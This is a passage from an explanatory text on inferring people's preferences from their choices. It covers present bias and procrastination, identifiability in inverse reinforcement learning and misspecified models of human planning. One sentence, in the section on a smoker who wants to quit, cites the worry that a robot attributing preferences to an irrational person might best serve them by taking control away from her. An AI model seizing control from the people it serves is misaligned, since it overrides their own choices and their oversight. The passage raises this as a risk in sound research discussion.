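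Under the discounting model, the estimate of the reward rises and the estimate of her noise hardly changes. The average reward is 6.25 across the four combinations that fit, compared with 3.0 across the 16 that fitted the waiting. The model also predicts that she will leave the next task to the last minute, which seems a more sensible conclusion to draw from nine days of procrastination.

But the discounting model does better only because its prior includes very steep discounting. Three of the four combinations have k = 4, which makes tomorrow's reward worth a fifth of today's, and the fourth has k = 2. If the textbook's prior had stopped at k = 1, no combination would have produced eight days of waiting followed by work, and this model too could have explained the behavior only as noise.

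### Waiting for an easier day

Both models also assume that the task takes the same effort every day, which is often untrue of real tasks. Suppose someone doesn't discount and values the reward at 6. The work takes 1 unit of effort on one day in ten, when she has a free afternoon, and 5 units on other days. She sees each morning which kind of day it is. Her best plan is to wait for an easy day, and to do the work on the last day however much effort it takes. She will wait eight days and work on the ninth at least 43% of the time (0.9⁸), even though her choices are consistent and free of noise.

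Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, asked whether an observer could ever tell such a person from a procrastinator by looking only at when they finish. They used a common simplification of hyperbolic discounting:

U = u₀ + βδu₁ + βδ²u₂ + βδ³u₃ + …

Here u₀ is the utility she gets now and u₁ is the utility in the next period. The long-run factor δ discounts exponentially. The factor β reduces everything that isn't immediate by the same proportion, so a β below 1 means *present bias*. With β = 0.9 and δ close to 1, $110 tomorrow is worth about $99, less than $100 now. If both payments are moved a month later, β reduces them by the same proportion and she prefers the $110.

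They made several assumptions that favour the observer. Each day's payoff from doing the task is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, which the person knows but the observer doesn't. The observer knows, as if from unlimited data, the exact probability that the person completes the task on each day if she hasn't already. If the distribution could change, the problem would be hopeless, because we could explain any pattern by saying that the task happened to be easier on the days when people did it.

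Their first result is that this probability never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever β and δ are. It makes sense to be choosy early on, when there are many chances of an easier day, and less so as those chances run out. A rush before the deadline is therefore not evidence of present bias, although some researchers had treated it that way. Heidhues and Strack cite a study that classed people as procrastinators if they chose their health plan close to the deadline.

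Their main result is stronger. For any series of completion probabilities between 0 and 1 that never falls, and any values of β and δ, some distribution of payoffs would lead a sophisticated person to behave exactly as observed. The same holds for a fully naive person if δ is below 1 and there is a penalty for missing the deadline.

In a two-day version, two people each have a form to complete and face a penalty of 10 on the third day if they don't. Neither discounts the future except through β.

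| | Consistent, β = 1 | Present-biased, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on 25%, 25% and 50% of days | 2, 8, 12 | 1, 4, 12 |
| Does it on day 1 if the effort is below | 7.5 | 3.1 |
| Does it on day 2 if the effort is below | 10 | 5 |
| Probability of doing it on day 1 | 25% | 25% |
| Probability on day 2 if still undone | 50% | 50% |

On the second day, each person compares the effort with the penalty, which the biased person counts as only 5. On the first day, the consistent person expects to lose 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 if she leaves the form until tomorrow, so she does it only if today's effort is less than 7.5. The biased person expects to lose 6.25 but counts it as half that, so she does the form only if today's effort is less than 3.125. Her bias makes her more inclined to wait, but she also finds the form easier on good days, and the two differences cancel out. The numbers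 are the same whether she is naive or sophisticated.

For sophisticated people, Heidhues and Strack's proof extends this to any number of days. It puts one possible payoff at each day's cutoff, the payoff at which the person is indifferent between working and waiting. It sets the probabilities to match the observed completion rates and solves linear equations for the cutoffs. The proof for naive people starts from guessed cutoffs, builds a distribution that matches the observed completion rates, and calculates the cutoffs that distribution would produce. It then shows that some set of guessed cutoffs equals the calculated set.

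Ordinary distributions can also make people with different values of β hard to tell apart, so the problem isn't limited to distributions like these, which may seem contrived. In one of their examples, two people have 30 days to pay a parking fine, and the effort of paying follows a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. One person has β = 1 and the other has β = 0.8, with slightly different settings for the curve. Their completion probabilities differ by less than half a percentage point on every day, and both are just over 73% on the last.

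Ordinary assumptions can also make a consistent person look present-biased. In another example, the person is perfectly consistent (β = 1) and her payoffs follow a uniform distribution. The observer knows the mean, the spread and δ, but not the distribution's shape. An observer who assumes a normal distribution estimates β at about 0.82. Assuming a logistic distribution, which the softmax rule implies when hidden payoffs cause the randomness in a choice between two options, gives 0.76. Assuming an extreme-value distribution gives about 0.56. The normal distribution fits so well that a real data set would be unlikely to reveal the error. Longer records don't necessarily help either. In a variant where the true β is 0.9, the estimates move further from it as the observer sees more periods.

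The textbook's observer could infer a discount rate from completion times only because she assumed the effort was known and constant. That can be a fair assumption for a task such as taking a daily pill, and nine days of waiting are then informative. For a tax return or a referee report, the conclusion about procrastination comes mostly from that assumption.

Alice's walk is better evidence of inconsistency than a late tax return because there is a nearer donut branch. If the two branches are identical and she knows it, no consistent preference makes the far one worth the walk, whereas putting off a tax return until an easier day can be sensible. If the observer doesn't assume the branches are identical, they can't rule out that Alice likes the far one better.

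### Evidence beyond completion times

Heidhues and Strack show that an observer can infer more about a person's preferences if she also learns, each day, how much the person would pay to be rid of the task. For a tax return, she could ask how much the person would pay to have someone else file it immediately, with no hassle. In the two-day example, if the form would take 12 units of effort on the second day, the consistent person would give up as much as 10 to avoid it and the biased person only 5.

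Their method uses the way these amounts change over time. If someone waits because an easier day may come, her payoffs must vary a lot, and the value of waiting must drop quickly as the days run out. It drops more slowly if she waits because she is impatient. The method needs a lot of data. In their example with uniform payoffs, five days of answers reveal almost nothing about β, while 20 days give a precise estimate if the observer already knows δ. The exact result also requires a sophisticated person for whom each extra pound is worth the same, although they say numerical methods can relax both conditions.

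In this setting, offering the person an earlier deadline is not a useful test, because the observer would learn nothing about her bias if she refused. Someone who knows she procrastinates might seem likely to want an earlier deadline, but it removes some of the chances of an easy day, and Heidhues and Strack prove that even a sophisticated, present-biased person never wants that.

Changing the situation may be more useful. O'Donoghue and Schneider, who with Ori Heffetz had found a similar ambiguity in when people pay parking tickets, point out that Heidhues and Strack consider a fixed environment with a single deadline. If the penalty in the two-day example rises from 10 to 13, the consistent person becomes willing to do the form on the second day however much effort it takes, since even 12 units is now less than the penalty. Her completion probabilities rise to 50% and 100%. The biased person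 counts the new penalty as 6.5, so her decisions don't change and her probabilities stay at 25% and 50%. The change distinguishes these two people, though a sceptic could look for another pair who would respond to it in the same way.

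## What no sequence of choices can settle

In Heidhues and Strack's model, an observer couldn't infer how patient a person was even from unlimited data on when she finished a task. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Preferences can be unidentifiable even when the agent is much simpler than a procrastinator.

Suppose the observer knows exactly how the agent plans, what the agent believes and where each action leads. Real observers rarely know how someone plans, but this assumption lets us see what remains uncertain when nothing else is wrong. Suppose also that the observer can watch for as long as she likes. By counting how often the agent takes each action in each state, she can learn the whole policy, at least for the states the agent visits. She still has to infer the utilities from the policy.

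### Indifference, constants and units

An agent that plans perfectly but doesn't care about anything could do anything, since every action is equally good to it. An observer can therefore explain any behavior by saying that the agent has a utility of zero for everything. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no number of further observations can rule out this explanation, and they exclude such agents from their analysis.

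The problem disappears if the agent follows the softmax rule, because an indifferent softmax agent chooses each action equally often. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) think the zero-utility example has misled people into believing that preferences are never identifiable.

Adding the same bonus to every step makes no difference to the agent's choices if all its options have the same number of steps. It also makes no difference if the agent continues forever and discounts exponentially by a factor of γ per step, because a bonus of c per step then adds c/(1 − γ) to every option. But it matters when the agent can choose how soon to stop. In the town with the closed noodle shop, adding 1.5 to every block turns the cafe-goer into the stroller, who usually takes the long road.

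Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number never changes what a perfect planner does. For a softmax agent, doubling the utilities has the same effect as doubling α, so the observer can infer the scale only if she already knows α. Amin and Singh regard utilities that differ only by an added constant or in their units as representing the same preferences, just as a price can be written in dollars or cents.

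### Potential shaping

Suppose the cafe-goer gains 5 whenever she reaches a certain corner halfway along the long road, and loses 5 whenever she leaves it. The two cancel, so her total for the long road is still 4, and she still takes it 12% of the time. However long the observer watches, she can't tell whether the cafe-goer loves arriving at this corner and hates leaving it, or doesn't care about it at all.

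The general version is called *potential shaping*. We give each state s any number Φ(s), its *potential*, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the example, γ is 1, and the potential is 5 in the corner and 0 everywhere else.

To see why this doesn't affect choices, let V(s′) be the original value of being in the next state, and suppose that the extra payments lower it by Φ(s′). The new value of an action is then

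EU_new(s, a) = average of [U + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′))] = EU(s, a) − Φ(s)

The terms in Φ(s′) cancel, so every action in state s loses the same amount, Φ(s). The ranking of the actions stays the same, and so do the softmax probabilities, which depend only on differences. The value of being in s therefore falls by Φ(s), just as we supposed that the value of being in s′ falls by Φ(s′). For a walk that ends, we can apply this argument backwards from the end, one step at a time.

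The potential has to be zero wherever a walk ends. If the cafe had a potential of 5, the walker would gain 5 by eating there and never lose it afterward, so she would choose it over other restaurants more often.

Ng and colleagues described potential shaping in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They wanted to know which extra rewards a programmer could add without changing the best policy. They proved that, apart from rescaling, any addition other than potential shaping could change the best policy in some decision problem. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, traces the idea to work by Porteus in 1975.

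### How much freedom is left

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy. Their agent carries on for ever with a known γ below 1 and a known α, and values the future with the same logarithm as in recursive logit. Its rewards depend on the state and the action. If it takes every action with some positive probability P(a | s), we can choose any number v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward function fits both the policy and those numbers:

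r(s, a) = (1/α) ln P(a | s) + v(s) − γ × average of v(s′)

Here v(s) is the value of being in state s, so the policy provides no information about the value of any state.

We can check this by counting. A town with 1,000 corners and four turns at each has 4,000 rewards to infer. The observer learns four probabilities at each corner, but only three are independent because the four add up to 1. So she has 3,000 equations and 4,000 unknowns, and the 1,000 missing numbers are the values of the corners.

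This freedom is enough to remove the cafe from the cafe-goer's preferences. Suppose a road-lover gains 2 from setting out along the direct road and cares about nothing else, including distance and food. Her two options are worth 2 and 0, while the cafe-goer's are worth 6 and 4. The difference is the same, so she also takes the long road 12% of the time. The observer can't tell from these walks whether the walker wants lunch or just likes the first block of one road. In terms of potential shaping, each place on the roads has a potential equal to the value of the rest of the cafe-goer's walk from there, so the rewards added along the way exactly cancel her interest in the meal.

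In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) considered a wider range of rewards and agents. Their agents also carry on indefinitely in a known environment, but the reward can depend on where an action happens to lead. They proved that unlimited data from a softmax agent determine the reward except for potential shaping and *redistribution*, which changes the rewards for an action's possible results while keeping their average the same. This holds whether the agent values the future with the logarithm or assumes that it will act perfectly after the current step.

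An observer learns less from a perfect planner than from a softmax agent. The perfect planner always takes the direct road, whether it is better by 2 or by 200, so the observer learns which actions are best but not by how much. A softmax agent's mistakes provide that information, because the worse a mistake is, the less often she makes it. She also eventually tries every action, whereas a perfect planner may never enter much of the town, and the observer learns very little about the planner's preferences there.

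### When the map changes

Ambiguity isn't always a problem. If the observer only wants to predict the walker's route through the same town, the cafe-goer and road-lover explanations work equally well. Skalse and colleagues say that an application can tolerate an ambiguity if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same answer.

The corner that gives 5 and takes it back is harmless whatever new streets the council opens, because any walk through it still gains 5 and loses 5. Potential shaping cancels out on every map, provided that γ stays the same and the payments depend on the places the walker moves between.

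A detour, however, can distinguish the road-lover from the cafe-goer. Suppose workmen close the direct road after its first block and send everyone one block across to the end of the long road's first block. The cafe-goer now has to walk seven blocks if she starts on the direct road and six if she takes the long road. These routes are worth 3 and 4 to her, so she chooses the direct road 27% of the time. If the observer thinks the walker is a road-lover who doesn't mind being diverted, the observer's prediction will still be 88%.

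Potential shaping is harmless when it covers every possible move. The same shaping would then also make the road-lover lose 3 by crossing between the roads, and she too would choose the direct road 27% of the time. But nobody could cross there before the diversion, so the observer had no evidence about the reward for crossing. The observer had learned rewards for actions such as "carry on", and the diversion changed where that action led.

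Redistribution can cause even worse errors. Earlier we considered a hiker who chooses between a long path with utility −3 and a short one where she slips 1% of the time. The table compares three hikers who all know the chance of a slip. The short path has an average utility of −1.1 for all three, so they behave identically until rain raises the chance of a slip to 30%.

| Hiker | Short path, no slip | Short path, slip | Takes the long path, 1% chance | Takes the long path, 30% chance |
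|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes slipping | −1 | −11 | 13% | 73% |
| Doesn't mind slipping | −1.1 | −1.1 | 13% | 13% |
| Loves slipping | −2 | 88 | 13% | below 0.1% |

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the probabilities of an action's possible results change in the new environment, then for any average reward we choose, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that average in the new environment. The observer's predictions for such actions therefore depend entirely on what she assumed before she saw any behaviour. We can use common sense to rule out that the hiker loves slipping, but not to determine how much she dislikes it. The theorem relies on redistributing reward among an action's possible results, which is impossible if rewards depend only on the state and the action.

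### The discount factor

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the discount factor γ. If she doesn't, she usually can't infer it from choices. Rust proved this in 1994, and Magnac and Thesmar proved a version of it in 2002, according to Abbring and Daljord's *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018).

Suppose the cafe gives a free lunch on Tuesday to anyone who has filled a stamp card by Monday. On Monday, the walker can eat at the cafe or stay at home, which has a utility of 0. If her card is nearly empty, she goes to the cafe half the time. If she needs only one more stamp, she goes 78.4% of the time. On Tuesday, the last day of the offer, she goes half the time if she has to pay and 88% of the time if lunch is free.

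She may be going on Monday to get the free lunch. The observer can calculate from her choices on Tuesday that the choice between a free lunch and staying at home is worth ln(1 + e²) = 2.13 to her, compared with ln 2 = 0.69 if she would have to pay for lunch. A full card is therefore worth 1.43 on Tuesday. On Monday, the last stamp raises the logarithm of her odds of going by 1.29, so she weights Tuesday by 1.29 ÷ 1.43 = 0.9.

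But she may never think about Tuesday and just enjoy filling the card. If that pleasure is worth 1.29, a γ of 0 fits her choices perfectly. So does any γ in between, with a pleasure of 1.29 − 1.43γ. In longer problems too, the observer can pick any γ, calculate what the future would be worth, and attribute the rest of each choice to immediate utility.

These explanations make different predictions if the cafe cancels the free lunch but keeps stamping cards. A walker who was thinking of Tuesday now goes on Monday half the time, while one who enjoys filling cards still goes 78.4% of the time.

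Many economists deal with the problem by fixing the discount factor at a plausible value such as 0.95. An alternative is an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that something affects the future without affecting immediate utility. With the stamp card, the observer could assume that Monday's lunch is equally enjoyable however many stamps the walker has. That rules out the pleasure of filling the card and leaves 0.9 as the only answer. Abbring and Daljord describe a study by Rossi that used the same assumption for petrol stations, where customers bought more often as they neared a reward.

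They also discuss an American insurance plan for prescription drugs in which patients paid 25% of their expenses between $275 and $2,510 a year, then all of their expenses from there to $5,726. If someone considers only today's bill, she won't cut back until her expenses reach $2,510. If she looks ahead, she may cut back when she gets close to that amount late in the year. The exclusion restriction is that a given drug does her as much good when her expenses for the year have reached $1,000 as when they have reached $2,000.

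Abbring and Daljord showed that one exclusion restriction generally leaves a short list of candidates for the discount factor, apart from values very close to 1. In one of their examples, 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same choices equally well. Economists had often assumed that one restriction was enough to determine the factor. In the stamp card example, Tuesday's value didn't depend on γ because Tuesday was the last day. In a longer problem it does, and the same behaviour can come from caring a little about a large future difference or a lot about a small one.

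The inferred preferences are unique in some common problems, including those where one action removes the effects of the past. Replacing a bus engine does this, because a new engine is the same whatever the mileage of the old one. A present-biased agent has two discount factors, and identifying both takes at least two exclusion restrictions, according to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025).

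Another advantage of an exclusion restriction is that the data can contradict it. Without any restrictions, the model can fit every pattern of choices. With one, it may be that no discount factor fits, and then the observer knows she has assumed something false. But even if some discount factor does fit, the restriction could still be wrong, because someone who enjoys filling stamp cards would look like someone who plans for Tuesday.

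### Walks of a fixed length

Potential shaping cancels out because the walker always later loses the reward she gained. If her walk stops after a fixed number of steps, wherever she is, she can end it at the corner and keep the reward of 5. Her behavior near the end then shows whether she cares about the corner.

Kim and colleagues used this to find conditions under which one map is enough. In their setting, the result of each action is certain, and the walker starts from a known place and can get from anywhere to anywhere else. She chooses among whole routes by the softmax rule, and her rewards don't change over time. The observer can work out the routes' total rewards, up to a constant, from their probabilities. This gives one equation per route, and the observer has to solve these equations for the rewards of the individual steps.

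The equations have a unique solution, again up to a constant, if the walk is long enough and the map is *aperiodic*, which means that no number above 1 divides the length of every round trip. On a periodic map, such as an ordinary grid of streets, no walk is long enough. We can colour the grid's corners black and white like a chessboard, so that every block joins a black corner to a white one and every round trip has an even number of blocks. Every ten-block walk that starts on a black corner then visits six black corners and five white ones. If the walker gained an extra 1 at each black corner, every such walk would gain 6, and she would make the same choices.

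Letting her stand still for a step solves this, because she can then spend more of her time on black corners if she likes them. Kim and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values should design the maze so that the mouse can stay in place.

Cao and colleagues extended the result to actions with uncertain outcomes, but it then also requires the agent to have enough control over where she goes. If a taxi took the walker to a random corner no matter which one she asked for, she would ask for every corner equally often, even if she strongly preferred one.

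They also found that a single map can be enough for an agent who carries on forever, if her rewards depend only on where she is, not on what she does there. When she can choose between two corners, the observer can infer the difference in their values from her choice. The observer can combine these differences if a chain of such choices links every place on the map. The chessboard town fails this test too, because the walker never has to choose between a black corner and a white one. The assumption about rewards also excludes the road-lover from the start, because she likes setting out on a particular road rather than being in a particular place.

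### Watching the same person on several maps

Another solution is to change the map and watch again. In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like another square, y, that lies on some of the shortest paths. One maze can't distinguish these explanations. The experimenter then moves the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y is only 4. If the agent goes to y, she learns that it likes y too and gets some idea of how much.

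If the experimenter could build any environment, she would need surprisingly few. Amin and Singh assume that the agent plans perfectly and has a reward for each place, and that the experimenter sees its whole policy in each environment. She first pairs up the places and lets the agent stay in one or move permanently to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best place, and she finds the worst place in the same way. She then measures the reward of every other place much as Tom's experimenter measured his liking for pizza, by adjusting the odds of a gamble between the best place and the worst until the agent is indifferent between gambling and staying where it is.

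She can test all the places at once, because the policy shows what the agent would do in each. For 100 places, she needs about 7 environments to find the best place, 7 to find the worst, and 7 more to measure the rest to within 0.01 on a scale from worst to best.

Experimenters can't send a mouse anywhere at random, but they can move walls. Amin and Singh tested this on simulated mazes with 100 squares, one with a reward of 10, five with a reward of 1, and the rest with nothing. On average, even the best single-maze method got the reward of some square wrong by more than 5. They also proved that an experimenter with a limited set of mazes can do nearly as well as possible by always picking the one expected to rule out the most reward functions. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which they wrote with Nan Jiang, studies how to use repeated tasks to predict behaviour in new ones.

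Cao and colleagues proved that observing a softmax agent in two environments can identify its rewards up to a constant, provided the environments differ sufficiently in their discount factors or in where actions lead. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of potential shaping. The observer fails only if shaping the rewards one way in the first environment and another way in the second can give the same result. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments and to experts whose actions have the same effects but whose discount factors differ.

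Suppose the walker has a γ of 0.9 for each step and chooses between two equally good routes, one of which passes a corner with a potential of 5. She gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on reaching the corner and loses 5 one step later, which she discounts to 4.5. The gain and loss cancel, so she takes each route half the time. If her γ were 0.5, with the same gain and loss, she would discount the loss to 2.5. The corner would then be worth 2 to her, and she would take that route 88% of the time. A walker who doesn't care about the corner would still take each route half the time.

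An experimenter can't make the walker less patient at will, but she could end the walk with 44% probability after each step. The walker would then count each step about half as much as the one before, since 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.504.

The two environments also have to differ enough for the effect to show in a realistic amount of data. If γ changed only from 0.9 to 0.91, the corner would be worth −0.05 and the walker would pass it 49% of the time instead of 50%. The observer would need thousands of walks to notice. Cao and colleagues warn that when two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policy can become large errors in the rewards. The method also works only if the walker has the same tastes on both maps and knows that the map has changed.

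Skalse and colleagues show that an observer could also get the missing information from a single map by asking the walker to compare parts of walks. For example, the observer might ask whether the walker would rather walk one block and stop at the corner or not set out at all. A gain of 5 on arrival would affect the answer, because the walk stops before the walker has to give it back. With unlimited comparisons like this, and softmax errors of a known size, the observer could infer the reward of every possible move on the map. Comparisons of complete walks wouldn't be enough, because potential shaping cancels out over a complete walk.

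## When the observer's model of the agent is wrong

Even an observer who knew exactly how the walker plans couldn't infer everything the walker wants. Real observers don't know exactly how anyone plans, so they assume perfect planning, softmax errors or a particular bias, and few people fit any of these exactly. An observer's model is *misspecified* if it doesn't include the way the agent actually decides. The observer may then become confident that the agent has preferences it doesn't have.

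### The contrary walker

The cafe-goer takes the direct road 88% of the time, because it is worth 6 to her and the long road is worth 4. A contrary walker might hate the cafe, enjoy every block of walking, and tend to choose whatever she likes least. Her utilities are the cafe-goer's with the signs reversed, so the direct road is worth −6 to her and the long road −4. If α is −1, the softmax rule gives the worse option the higher probability, and she also takes the direct road with probability e⁶ ÷ (e⁶ + e⁴) = 0.88.

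A diversion could expose the road-lover, who cared only about the first block of one road, but not the contrary walker. She gives each option the negative of the value the cafe-goer gives it and then favours the lowest value, so the two behave alike on every map.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) build a general argument from cases like this. They use *planner* to mean whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy. Their argument has five premises.

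1. Behaviour comes from a reward function and a planner, and the observer sees neither.
2. For any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed policy.
3. So no amount of behaviour can rule out a reward function.
4. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because some absurd pairs of planner and reward are about as simple as any pair that fits.
5. The pair that we would consider reasonable is more complex than these.

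"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) concludes that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about what people want or how well they pursue it that she can't get from watching them.

The second premise holds because a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy fits any reward function. The table lists this explanation of the cafe-goer's walk along with some others.

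| How she plans | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Plans well | To reach the cafe by a short walk |
| Picks the worst plan | To avoid the cafe and keep walking |
| Follows a fixed rule, whatever she wants | Nothing |
| Considers only the next step | To make exactly the turns she makes |
| Considers only the next step and picks the worst | To avoid exactly the turns she makes |

Someone who wanted to help the walker would have to act on one of these explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, his loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss anyone could have under any reward function.

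### Does simplicity settle it?

A preference for simple explanations kept the observer from inventing an errand for every stray step, but it gives little reason to reject the contrary walker. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding two minus signs to a program for the cafe-goer turns it into a program for the contrary walker. The pairs in the last three rows of the table require only a program for the policy and a few extra instructions.

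A few extra instructions can still make an explanation much less probable. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of program, so if the minus signs add ten bits, the contrary walker starts out about 1,000 times less probable than the cafe-goer. Behaviour never changes those odds, because both explanations predict it equally well. But the ten bits depend on the programming language, and a language with a basic operation for finding the worst option would favour the contrary walker. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that someone could even design a language in which the reasonable pair is a single character. Their results apply to languages in which operations such as finding a maximum or reversing a sign take only a short program.

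The fifth premise is a conjecture. If the walker had simple tastes and a simple way of planning, the shortest description of her policy would probably describe those tastes and that way of planning. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one. They can be much shorter only if the reasonable pair contains a lot of information that the policy doesn't.

Armstrong and Mindermann give several reasons to think that the way a brain plans has complexity beyond that of the behaviour it produces. A full account of someone's irrationality has to include many numbers, such as how much an irrelevant figure changes what she will pay for chocolate and for wine. Views about what is rational differ between cultures, and one person's views change over time. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one. These are good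 reasons to think that human judgments of rationality are complicated, but weaker reasons to think that planning itself adds complexity beyond that of the behaviour.

Other ways of measuring simplicity don't remove the problem. Penalizing explanations that take a long time to compute doesn't rule out the explanation that a walker wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, because that explanation takes no longer to compute than her policy. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or the reward alone, also fails because each absurd pair of planner and reward has one trivial part.

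A more promising reply is to look at how the person decides. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand, and Bob is playing confidently. She may want his money and calculate from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his manner that his cards are better. She calls either way, although the two rewards are opposites. An observer who could see her decision procedure could tell which reward she had, provided he knew what the parts of the procedure referred to.

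People also interpret one another all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions, so their argument doesn't imply that inferring preferences is hopeless. The modest assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want is enough to exclude the contrary walker, but it doesn't identify which mistakes people make.

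### A hundred days of work

Even a model much closer to the truth than these can lead the observer to infer the wrong preferences. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts her behavior on 99% of the days. A model that includes the goal could predict her behavior on all of them, but a minor error in it could lower its accuracy below 99%.

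Suppose, for example, that the enjoyment model gives a probability of 0.99 to her doing the task on any day. The goal model correctly predicts that she will stop for the goal on the last day, but it also predicts that she will take one day in 20 off, which she never does. It therefore gives each of her actual choices a probability of 0.95.

The goal model gives the agent's choice on the last day 0.95 ÷ 0.01 = 95 times the probability that the enjoyment model gives it. On every other day, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.99 = 0.96. After 99 days of work and one day at the goal, an observer who started with even odds favours the goal model by 1.6 to 1. If the goal had taken 199 days of work, she would favour the enjoyment model by 39 to 1.

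The longer record still has only one informative day, and it adds a hundred days on which a small error accumulates. Bayes' rule updates on how well each model predicts each step, even when the models differ on that step for reasons unrelated to what the person wants. The observer could fix this error by inferring how often she takes days off, but a real model would have other errors that nobody had thought of.

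If a shortcut to the goal appears, the enjoyment model predicts that she will carry on with the boring task, while the goal model predicts that she will take the shortcut.

A truer model can predict worse than a less true one. Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect the opposite when behaviour is detailed. For example, someone studying for an exam chooses topics that will be on it, so a model that includes the exam should predict those choices better. But they give a historical counterexample from language, where programs that treated a sentence as a chain of words predicted the next word better than programs that used its grammatical structure, although linguists think that the structure is real. The example doesn't show how often this happens with models of people's plans.

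### One person over time, or many people once

To see a plan unfold, an observer needs a record of the same person over time, which economists call *panel data*. Steinhardt and Evans expect that most available data will instead be short snapshots of many people. If a candidate's support rises by two points between polls of different voters, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her while 4% switched away.

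Suppose a camera in our town counts 50 people on each road every day but can't recognize anyone. There may be 50 residents who like the long walk and 50 who don't. Or 50 visitors may arrive each day and stay for two. On the first day they take the long road to look for noodles, and on the second, knowing that the shop is closed, they take the direct road. The daily counts are the same in both cases, so even a thousand days of counts wouldn't distinguish a taste for walking from a false belief that the noodle shop is open. Two days of records that identified each person would distinguish them by showing whether people switch roads.

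Long records can also be incomplete in a way that favours the wrong model. An internet company may have a log of a student reading course notes every evening, but no record of her passing the exam or getting a job as a result. In the 99-day example, such a log would stop just before the only day that gives evidence against the enjoyment explanation.

### The smoker who wants to quit

In these examples, the observer misses a fact about what the person wants. For some people, it is less clear what that fact would be. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. He may deny the health risks, or expect to start again whatever he does. He might also say that he wants to quit.

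On the choice-based view, Bob prefers smoking. This predicts what he does, and Steinhardt and Evans concede that it would still do so in a wide range of hypothetical situations. He pays for his cigarettes, whereas saying he wants to quit is free, and he may say it because people expect him to. Dismissing what people do is also risky because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, a robot that attributed preferences to an irrational person might best serve those preferences by taking control away from her.

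Steinhardt and Evans think that Bob's smoking doesn't show that he values it, because he may be addicted. They expect that a machine helping him wouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments. They deny that this is paternalism, because the machine would be following Bob's own values. They also describe the view that people's choices are a better guide to their values when they have had time to think, consult experts or try out the options. On that view, what Bob would choose after reflection is better evidence of his values than what he does during a craving.

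Perhaps neither Bob's smoking nor his statement expresses a settled preference. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people's assessments of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. If Bob wants to quit when an interviewer asks first about his health, but not when she asks first about his pleasures, there may be no single utility function that describes him.

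Someone who only wants to forecast cigarette sales can go by what Bob does, but someone who wants to help him has good reason to give more weight to what he endorses, especially if he gives the same answer when he is calm, well informed and asked in different ways. More records of him smoking won't settle whether his behavior or his endorsement reflects his preference, because we would expect him to smoke on either view. The hyperbolic model of temptation doesn't settle it either, because it assumes an answer by defining his preference as his utility before discounting.

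### Learning how people plan

An observer who doesn't want to assume a particular bias could try to learn from data how people plan. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An observer who assumed hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that she enjoys long nights of writing.

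Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated agents in 14-by-14 mazes, where seven squares had a reward or a penalty. One agent planned perfectly. The other five were a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated one, an agent that looked only a few steps ahead, and two that were over- or underconfident about where their moves would lead. Each of the six also had a softmax version, making 12 agents in all.

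The researchers used a neural network as the planner and trained it to reproduce the agents' behaviour. In one version, they gave the program 7,000 examples with known rewards, then had it infer the rewards in another 1,000. In another version, they gave it no rewards, so it had to learn the planner and the rewards together. They first trained this planner to imitate a perfect one. For comparison, they ran an exact planning calculation in place of the network.

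Each method's score was the share of the maximum reward that someone would collect by planning perfectly for the rewards it inferred. A second measure was how often the method predicted an agent's moves after the walls had changed.

| Method | Reward collected, average of 12 agents | Reward collected, perfect planner | Moves predicted, perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67% | 87% | 61% |
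| Assume softmax errors | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Learn both, starting from a perfect planner | 86% | 89% | 64% |
| Learn both from scratch | 3% | 3% | 72% |
| Exact planning calculation | 72% | 98% | 26% |

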